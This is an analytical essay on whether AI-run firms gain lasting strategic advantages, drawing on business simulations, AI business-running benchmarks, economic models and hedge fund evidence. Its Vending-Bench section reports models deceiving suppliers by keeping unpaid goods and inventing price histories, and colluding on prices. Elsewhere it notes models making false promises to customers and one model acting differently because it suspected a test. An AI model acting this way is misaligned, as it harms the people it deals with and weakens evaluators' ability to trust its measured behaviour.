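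Besides picking winners among other people's projects, a strategist has to commit money over several years and live with the consequences. To test this, Allen and McDonald used Back Bay Battery, a business-school teaching simulation in which the player runs a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At the start, an established technology brings in about 80% of revenue and an emerging one brings in the rest.

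Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a limited research budget. Around the fourth year, foreign competition reduces sales of the old technology. The new technology needs several years of investment before it pays off, but it may then grow very quickly. Players usually do best by funding it early while keeping the old business profitable.

Allen and McDonald ran the simulation hundreds of times with 34 AI models. They changed the names of the company and its products because several models had already learned how to win the original. Their score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. They compared the models' results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

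Models from 2022 and 2023 did much worse than the students. The best models from late 2024 and early 2025, such as o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the students' average, but GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, released later in 2025, fell below it. The weaker new models tended to make good profits from the old technology while neglecting its replacement. GPT-5, for instance, recommended pausing all research on the new technology.

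This looks like incumbent inertia, the same weakness that makes human-run pioneers vulnerable to followers. Part of it may come from the scoring, since nobody told the players whether to maximise profit, revenue or growth. A player that scored 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and zero for the new technology would get 0.4 overall, less than a player that scored 0.6 on each, although an owner who wanted cash within eight years would prefer the first.

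But misunderstanding the goal can't fully explain the result. When Allen and McDonald told the models to emphasise the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly. o3-mini did much worse, because it spent so heavily on the new technology that the simulation dismissed it early for making losses. The students also had the advantage of taking a course on this kind of dilemma.

Deciding quickly gives no advantage in the simulation, because every player gets the same eight rounds. The models tested are also now at least a year old. For newer models, the best evidence comes from tests in which AI runs a small business.

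### What happens when AI runs a business

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, gives AI models simulated and real businesses to manage. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and has a simulated year to make money from a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with late deliveries and angry customers. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra held the record with an average final balance of $15,515, and the best score had been rising by about $822 a month.

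The best models work steadily all year and buy their goods cheaply. Those skills are useful for a manager but mostly operational rather than strategic.

Generally better models don't always do better on this test. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised that it was being tested, suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore be weak evidence of how it would manage a real business.

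Competition between AI-run businesses reduces what each one earns. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports how three models did alone and with their machines at the same location:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance when competing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

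All three models deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations. A real supplier might sue or stop selling to such a customer, so these balances probably overstate what the same behaviour would earn outside a simulation.

Results from real businesses are worse. In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with people to make and serve the food. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent hired staff, arranged electricity and obtained permits for outdoor seating. But it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes failed to order bread. Within about a month it had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales, though some of the spending went on setting up the café.

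An Andon Labs employee blamed the strange orders on the agent's limited memory, which made it forget what it had already bought. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the AI manager of a San Francisco shop similarly forgot a staff policy it had written. An AI strategist with this weakness could decide quickly and still fail to follow its own plan.

In the most recent test, models chose their own businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. All 15 businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) puts the total loss at $2,742, before the cost of running the models.

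Astra sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, including printed programmes for funerals and energy reports for builders, but it spent more on advertising than it earned. Neon made one sale, lost the most, and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Businesses that rush can lose money by making such promises.

Few people could make a new business profitable in 77 hours, so the losses alone don't show that the models are bad at strategy. A better comparison is the share of people who bought something after clicking on an advertisement, which was 1.7% for Fable and, according to Faisal, is typically about 4% for businesses run by people. Five businesses per model are too few to rank the models reliably.

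Another company's test shows that an AI model can work constantly and still attract few users. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours to expand a small iPhone app. It used its software tools 1,129 times and improved the code, but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new users. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

These tests cover very small businesses, and the models are improving quickly. The tests don't show how well an AI would perform as chief executive of a large company, where staff could correct its mistakes and handle the details. But they give no reason yet to think that removing human judgement improves a company's strategy.

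### When every firm delegates its strategy

Companies may delegate some decisions to AI long before it can do the whole job. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, argues that AI will enter strategy first where companies can most easily measure its performance. For example, a company can check a sales forecast within months but may need years to find out whether it entered the right market.

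*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a theoretical paper in the same *Special Issue on Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), models a market in which every firm lets its own AI choose its strategy. In the model, the firms learn to predict the results of their actions with almost perfect accuracy. They then settle into a stable pattern and rarely try anything new, even if a better strategy is available.

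Each firm's AI starts with a catalogue of possible business models, which may have billions of entries, and a set of theories about their results. In each period, the AI forecasts how much every business model would earn over a fixed number of future periods and chooses the best. The firm uses that model, and the AI updates the probability of each theory based on the result. The AI sees results only for business models the firm has used, so its forecasts for the others can stay wrong forever.

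The stable pattern is called a self-confirming equilibrium. Each firm does what is best according to its own forecasts, and the results don't contradict them. The paper proves that, with probability 1, the market will come as close to this state as desired after some finite time. The proof doesn't establish how long that takes.

In the paper's example, two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each firm's AI can choose to make 22.5, 30 or 45 units. One time in ten, random noise replaces the price with one of the other possible prices. At first, each AI forecasts a profit of 837 from 22.5 units, 778 from 30 and 534 from 45, so both choose 22.5.

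That happens to be half of what a monopolist would produce. Each firm earns about 959 on average, which reinforces the choice. But if one firm switched to 30 units, it would earn about 1,080. The other would still earn about 810, more than the 778 it expects from switching, so it would have no reason to respond. Neither AI discovers this because neither tries it, so prices stay high without any agreement or threat.

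Customers pay 55 under this arrangement, whereas the price would normally be 40 if each firm made 30 units. So competition between AI-run firms doesn't have to be fierce, even when every firm can decide instantly.

Behavior has been less settled in tests with real AI systems. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that three competing models began to coordinate prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The three models in the later test didn't collude. These simulations lasted one year, so they can't show whether the models would eventually have settled down. But a model that tries undercutting its rivals is less likely to get stuck in the way the paper describes.

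### What the result assumes

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The catalogues of business models and possible results are finite.
- The market always responds to the same choices with the same probabilities.
- Each AI's initial set of theories includes one that correctly predicts its own results.
- Each AI updates its beliefs correctly and chooses whatever its forecasts favour.

The third assumption is very generous to AI, as the paper acknowledges. The second is doubtful in many industries because tastes and technology change. When they do, old forecasts begin to fail, and an AI has a reason to experiment again. Lock-in is therefore most plausible in stable markets, where human-run pioneers also tend to keep their leads longer.

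The AI also stops experimenting only because its forecasts for the untried options are too low. If the AIs in the example had forecast a profit of 1,000 from making 30 units, both would have tried it. A firm could require its AI to test unfamiliar options occasionally, but the AI could test only a tiny fraction of a catalogue with billions of entries.

In the paper, a human manager can end the lock-in by adding a business model that wasn't in the catalogue. Suppose the catalogue for a retailer's AI has two models, competing on low prices and competing on high quality. The retailer's managers discover that customers disagree about what high quality means, so they add the option of serving one group especially well. The AI can then evaluate that option. If the firm adopts it, rivals may get results they didn't expect, and firms across the market start learning again before the market settles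 into a new pattern.

Managers may prefer not to search for a new business model. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so its future income is worth 1,000. A search has a 50% chance of finding a model that saves 20 a year. If it succeeds, the firm earns nothing for a year while the market adjusts. After that, either competition returns to its earlier, comfortable pattern and the firm keeps the saving, or competition intensifies and the firm loses 20 a year.

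By the paper's formula, a manager who is 90% sure that the comfortable pattern will return should be willing to spend up to 22 on the search. One who is only 75% sure should refuse even a free search, because the expected loss is 5. But a year with no profit is a harsh assumption. If the firm lost only half of that year's profit, the second manager would expect a gain of 20 before paying for the search.

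### If AI can add new options too

The paper assumes that an AI can combine existing ideas into strategies nobody has used, but that only humans can notice when the set of options is missing something and look for new ones. The paper supports this with research on AI's weaknesses in causal reasoning, learning from few examples and setting its own goals. That research dates from 2024 or earlier, and the paper leaves open whether the human advantage will last.

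It's also hard to say what counts as a new option. Fable came up with the business idea of same-day funeral programmes without a person suggesting it, but the paper might class the idea as a new combination of things the model already knew. If the catalogue includes everything an AI could produce by combining what it has learned, then by definition an AI can't add to it. The important question is whether strategies outside the catalogue are valuable enough for human-run firms to win with them.

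In a footnote, the paper concedes that the human doesn't need any special ability and only has to know about different options than the firm's AI does. A second AI with different information could therefore play the same role, if the firm allowed it to change the catalogue.

Suppose AI systems could do this as well as people. Each new business model a firm adopted could restart the learning process, and the market would keep changing as long as new ones arrived. If the number of possible business models is finite, the discoveries must eventually end and the market will settle again, but that could take a very long time. A firm would gain no advantage by keeping human managers to restart the process.

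An AI that tries to maximise the firm's value would still have an incentive to leave a profitable market alone. It would face the same calculation as the manager in the example, and it might decide not to search. A new entrant, whether run by people or AI, has more reason to try something different because it has no existing profits to protect.

If the paper's assumption holds, faster cycles would also bring the lock-in sooner. Suppose a market needs 20 cycles to settle. That takes 20 years with a 52-week cycle, but less than four with a 10-week cycle. The paper recommends that companies let AI make frequent choices among known options, while managers review less often whether to add new ones. A six-week review every four years would take up about 3% of a company's time, and its AI could keep running the existing strategy during the review.

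## Does evidence from human-run organisations apply to AI-run rivals?

Research on human-run organisations is a reasonable guide to how long a lead lasts once rivals can copy it. It is less useful for understanding a contest with a rival that does everything faster, and barely useful for one with a rival that makes better decisions.

### Much larger differences in speed

One objection to using this research is that it compares human-run companies only with each other. The fastest computer maker in Eisenhardt's study took six weeks to make a decision and the slowest took 18 months, a twelvefold difference. If an AI-run rival needed ten minutes for a decision that takes a board six weeks, it would be about 6,000 times as fast, far outside the range anyone has studied.

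But a head start is the difference in calendar time, not the ratio, so the AI-run rival would be only six weeks ahead of the board. The pioneers in the research often led by several years, much longer than the head start an instant decision would usually give.

The objection is stronger for a long series of decisions. A rival that both made and carried out its decisions faster could complete several strategy cycles in the time a human-run firm took to complete one. None of the studies of pioneers or decision speed followed such a contest. The modest average link between speed and performance comes from firms that all moved at human pace, and it might grow, level off or reverse at machine speed.

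Hedge funds offer the closest thing to a direct comparison. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) compared American hedge funds that use AI to predict prices and generate trading signals with funds that don't. Before 2017 the AI-driven funds earned about half a percentage point a month more, or roughly 6% a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary from America's National Bureau of Economic Research. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and even the funds that had adopted AI early lost their lead.

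Better managers don't seem to explain the AI funds' success, because these funds also beat non-AI funds run by the same adviser, by about 0.35 percentage points a month. The AI funds had not driven out the others by 2023, when they made up only 2.7% of the hedge funds in the sample.

The reason the lead disappeared is less clear. The 2025 version of the paper links the decline to the growth of AI-driven investing, which suggests competitors caught up. But AI funds' returns moved together less than other funds' returns did, so the AI funds were probably not all making the same trades. The other funds may have improved, or the easiest opportunities may have run out.

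This comparison is also a limited test of AI-run strategy. People founded the funds and could close them, and the early funds used much weaker AI than today's. A fund can also reverse a bad trade far more easily than a manufacturer can reverse a bad investment in a factory.

### Fast followers have to be fast

Another objection, which is partly right, is that the followers who overtook pioneers did so by responding quickly, so their success should not reassure a slow organisation. A company that takes a year to agree to copy a competitor is not a fast follower, and an AI-run rival could be very good at copying quickly.

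Human-run organisations that counted as fast have often taken years to act, though. In the post-war categories that Golder and Tellis studied, the early leaders entered an average of five years after the pioneer. In the meta-analysis of organisational speed, response speed was also less strongly linked to performance than decision speed or implementation speed.

AI could shorten these delays by making imitation faster. In the earlier example, rivals need about 25 months to copy a product. If AI made copying ten times as fast, they would need about two and a half months, and the pioneer would have far less time alone in the market. Competitors were already arriving sooner over the course of the twentieth century.

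When copying is faster, deliberation makes up a larger part of the total delay. A follower that deliberates for three months before copying used to take 12% longer than one that started immediately, but with the faster method it would take more than twice as long. If a board has to debate every response first, AI-assisted imitation will help the human-run company much less than it helps its rivals.

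A board can avoid this by deciding in advance how the company should respond. Suppose a retailer's directors spend six weeks a year setting limits for an AI system. It may match any price cut that leaves a profit margin of at least 5% and copy any new service that costs less than $1 million to introduce, but it must refer everything else to the directors. If competitors make 100 moves that year and the AI refers five, the company responds to the other 95 without waiting for a meeting.

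Armed forces do something similar with rules of engagement, which governments can debate for months beforehand so that soldiers can act within seconds. In fund management, SMU Cox's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* (2025) reports research by Xiaowen Hu and co-authors, which found that the best firms use AI alongside human expertise.

The five moves that the retailer's AI refers to the directors may be the most important ones, and the directors will sometimes fail to foresee which kinds of move matter. They may also raise the limits each year until they have little left to decide, which is the gradual loss of control that Hendrycks expects. Under this arrangement, slow deliberation need not slow every response, but the directors would have to defend their own role.

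### Do small advantages compound?

Even if one quick decision is worth little, a faster firm might gain a little every quarter. A firm that gains 1% on its rival each quarter will be about 49% ahead after ten years, which could be enough to ruin the rival.

That calculation assumes that every gain lasts forever. Suppose instead that each gain fades by 20% a quarter, as competitors copy it or customers lose interest. A gain of 1% is then worth 0.8% after one quarter and 0.64% after two. The total levels off when the losses from fading equal the new gain, which happens at about 5%. In general, the lead levels off at about

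*g*/*f*,

where *g* is the gain each quarter and *f* is the fraction of the existing lead that fades each quarter.

Economists have measured how quickly unusually high or low profits return to normal. Fama and French (2000), in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings*, estimated that the gap between a company's profitability and its expected level closes by about 38% a year, or 11% a quarter. Gschwandtner and Hauser (2016), in *Profit Persistence and Stock Returns*, compared the profits of 1,860 American firms from 1963 to 2006 with each firm's own long-run average. At the median firm, 39% of any deviation remained a year later, which means it shrank by about 21% a quarter.

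The table applies these rates to a firm that gains 1% every quarter.

| How quickly each gain fades | Lead after one year | Lead after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.1% | 49% |
| 11% a quarter (Fama and French) | 3.4% | 8.8% |
| 20% a quarter (the example) | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 21% a quarter (Gschwandtner and Hauser) | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The evidence therefore suggests that firms' advantages fade rather than compound indefinitely. *Successful in the Long Run* (Hirsch, 2018) reviewed 36 papers and found only moderate persistence in abnormal profits. It also found publication bias towards results showing persistence, so these profits may fade faster than the published estimates suggest. *Sustained competitive advantage* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2002) examined 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years and found that only a very small minority performed exceptionally well, and very rarely for long.

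Fama and French also found that profitability returns to normal faster when it is below its expected level. That is encouraging for a firm that has fallen behind, but bankrupt companies drop out of such data. Gschwandtner and Hauser acknowledge this survivorship bias but cite earlier work in which profits persisted about as much at firms that didn't survive.

These rates describe profits from every source, and nobody has measured how quickly the gains from faster decisions fade. Some differences in profit between firms also last. *On Modelling the Persistence of Profits in the Long Run* covers 156 American companies from 1950 to 1999. It finds that 46% of them never converged on the normal level of profit by one statistical method, and nearly 70% by another. Some of those companies stayed below the normal level, so a firm can trail for decades without disappearing.

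A faster rival might also gain more often. If it gained 1% every week while its existing lead still faded by 20% a quarter, the lead would level off at nearly 60%. If competitors learned to copy 13 times as fast, so that 20% faded every week, the limit would fall back to 5%. A human-run firm could therefore survive much faster innovation by its rival if it could also imitate much faster, but it would be in serious trouble if AI sped up only the rival.

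### What could lock in a gain

A small early gain puts the slower side at a lasting disadvantage only if something stops the gain from fading. Complex software may already do this. In *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*, Bessen (2023) argues that large firms have built internal systems that rivals find very hard to imitate. Walmart's, for example, manage more than 100,000 items per store and adjust stock quickly as demand changes. Bessen credits them with helping Walmart displace Sears and Kmart in the 1990s.

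Bessen measures disruption by the chance that one of the four largest firms in an industry drops out of the top four within four years. Across industries, this rate has halved since 2000. For banks, it fell from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% in the 2010s. A top-four bank would have a 55% chance of dropping out within 20 years if the rate stayed at 14.9%, and a 41% chance if it stayed at 10.1%.

Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, think investment in proprietary software accounts for most of the decline in disruption, and that the relationship is probably causal. They also considered mergers, economies of scale, research spending and lobbying as possible causes. The gap between leading firms and the next tier had not changed on those measures, but it had grown greatly for proprietary software investment.

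This seems to contradict *Schumpeter's ghost*, in which Wiggins and Ruefli found that competitive advantage had become significantly harder to sustain, but the two groups measured different things. A company can stay among the four largest by sales while its profits return to normal. Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2021) found a small fall in firms' chances of survival over time, but they caution against assuming that advantages have become short-lived everywhere.

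Bessen's work supplies the most plausible way for an AI-run rival to turn speed into a lasting lead. The rival could build a complicated system early, collect data that others can't get and make it hard for customers to leave. But the firms in Bessen's examples got their systems through enormous investment, and American firms now spend about $240 billion a year on such software. Sears would not have gained a system like Walmart's by deliberating for a few weeks less.

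AI may also weaken this kind of lock-in. As AI makes software cheaper to write, competitors should find it easier to reproduce the code, though they would still lack the data and working practices that surround it. Leading firms also sometimes open their systems to others. Amazon, for example, turned its internal computing platform into a cloud service, which start-ups can rent instead of building their own.

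States may find it hard to keep a military lead in software if superiority in cyber conflict is fleeting, which is one of the propositions Lohn considers.

### Rivals that are cheaper or better

This evidence can't rule out that AI-run rivals will win through lower costs or better decisions. Leads fade mainly because competitors copy whatever produced them. A human-run firm can match lower costs by buying the same AI, but it can match better strategic decisions only by letting AI make them.

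Investment funds again provide early evidence. *Generative AI and Asset Management* compares hedge funds that adopted generative AI after ChatGPT's release in 2022 with funds that didn't. The adopters' abnormal returns were 3% to 5% a year higher. It also examines ChatGPT outages to check whether AI was responsible. It attributes the gains to the funds' AI talent and to ChatGPT's strength in analysing information about individual companies, so the advantage seems to come largely from better analysis.

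Other kinds of investment fund gained nothing significant from adopting AI, so buying the same tools may not be enough for a firm without the skills to use them. People still ran the successful hedge funds, though, so the funds' results support using AI for analysis more directly than they support letting it set strategy.

In tests so far, businesses run by AI models have mostly lost money, but those results apply to current models. An AI system that ran companies as well as the best founders could run thousands at once, and studies comparing slower and faster human executives would help little in predicting the result.

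### Believing in a race

Firms may delegate strategy to AI because they think their rivals are doing so, whether or not delegation is profitable. Three recent experiments examined how information about competitors changes behaviour, though none tested delegation.

*Innovation without Borders*, an NBER working paper by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment covering 3,316 firms in 12 countries, run within a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. Senior executives first guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. On average, they guessed 14 percentage points too low for their own country and seven points too low for the three-country group.

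The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true figures. Those firms planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next year to AI, about a fifth more than the 8.33% planned by firms that received no information.

The firms responded mainly to domestic competitors. When a firm raised its estimate of the share of domestic peers that would invest in AI by one percentage point, it raised the planned AI share of its own investment by 0.57 percentage points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no statistically significant effect.

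Executives may have feared falling behind, or they may have taken their peers' investment as a sign that AI was useful. Baumann and colleagues couldn't cleanly separate the two motives. They found larger effects in less concentrated markets, where competition is probably stronger, but the estimates for those markets were statistically weak.

An earlier experiment had a different result. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave about half of roughly 3,000 Italian firms similar information about AI and robotics. The share of firms planning to adopt robotics rose by 6.7 percentage points. They found no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, though they couldn't rule out a modest one.

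The two results may be compatible. The Italian experiment tested whether firms planned to adopt AI, while the European one measured how much they planned to spend on it. In the European data, too, the effect on whether firms would invest in AI at all was statistically insignificant. News about competitors may persuade firms that already use AI to spend more without persuading other firms to start using it.

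People may also behave differently when the competitor is a machine. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people in Britain bid for a prize of 100 points in an auction where both bidders pay what they bid but only the higher one wins. Someone who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The rival then faces the same choice, so the bidding can climb well past the value of the prize.

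Each person played 30 rounds against another person or an AI system. Ferraz and Houf varied what they told people about the opponent separately from who the opponent was, without lying to anyone. Telling people that they faced or might face a human raised the median final price by 6.7 points. Telling them that they faced or might face an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points. Mentioning "an AI" without further detail had no detectable effect.

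The descriptions mostly changed how often people raised their own bid while they were winning. Ferraz and Houf suggest that people may feel a competitive urge against a human opponent but see pushing against an optimal machine as futile. If executives react similarly, news of a formidable AI-run rival might lead some to avoid a costly fight rather than join a race.

The auction can't show whether participants would hand their decisions to AI, because they had to bid for themselves. It also didn't test fear of a faster opponent, because the AI systems were designed to bid at human pace. The European experiment can't show whether firms would let AI choose their strategy, because a firm can invest heavily in AI without doing so.

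Even so, fear could lead firms to delegate strategy to AI where the speed isn't worth it. Suppose a firm would lose 3 through worse decisions if it delegated, and 10 if it kept strategy in human hands and speed turned out to be decisive. A board that sees a 40% chance that speed is decisive expects to lose 4 by keeping strategy in human hands, so it delegates. If the real chance is 10%, the expected loss is only 1, so delegating is a mistake.

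Other boards may take the firm's choice as evidence that delegation works. If that raises their estimates above 30%, they delegate too, and each new delegation makes the next board more worried. Firms across an industry could stop having humans set strategy this way, even if none of them had gained from being faster.

Accurate information could interrupt the process. In the European experiment, firms that had overestimated their domestic competitors' investment in AI tended to lower their own investment plans when they learned the truth. A board worried about AI-run rivals would need to know how many there were and how well they were performing.
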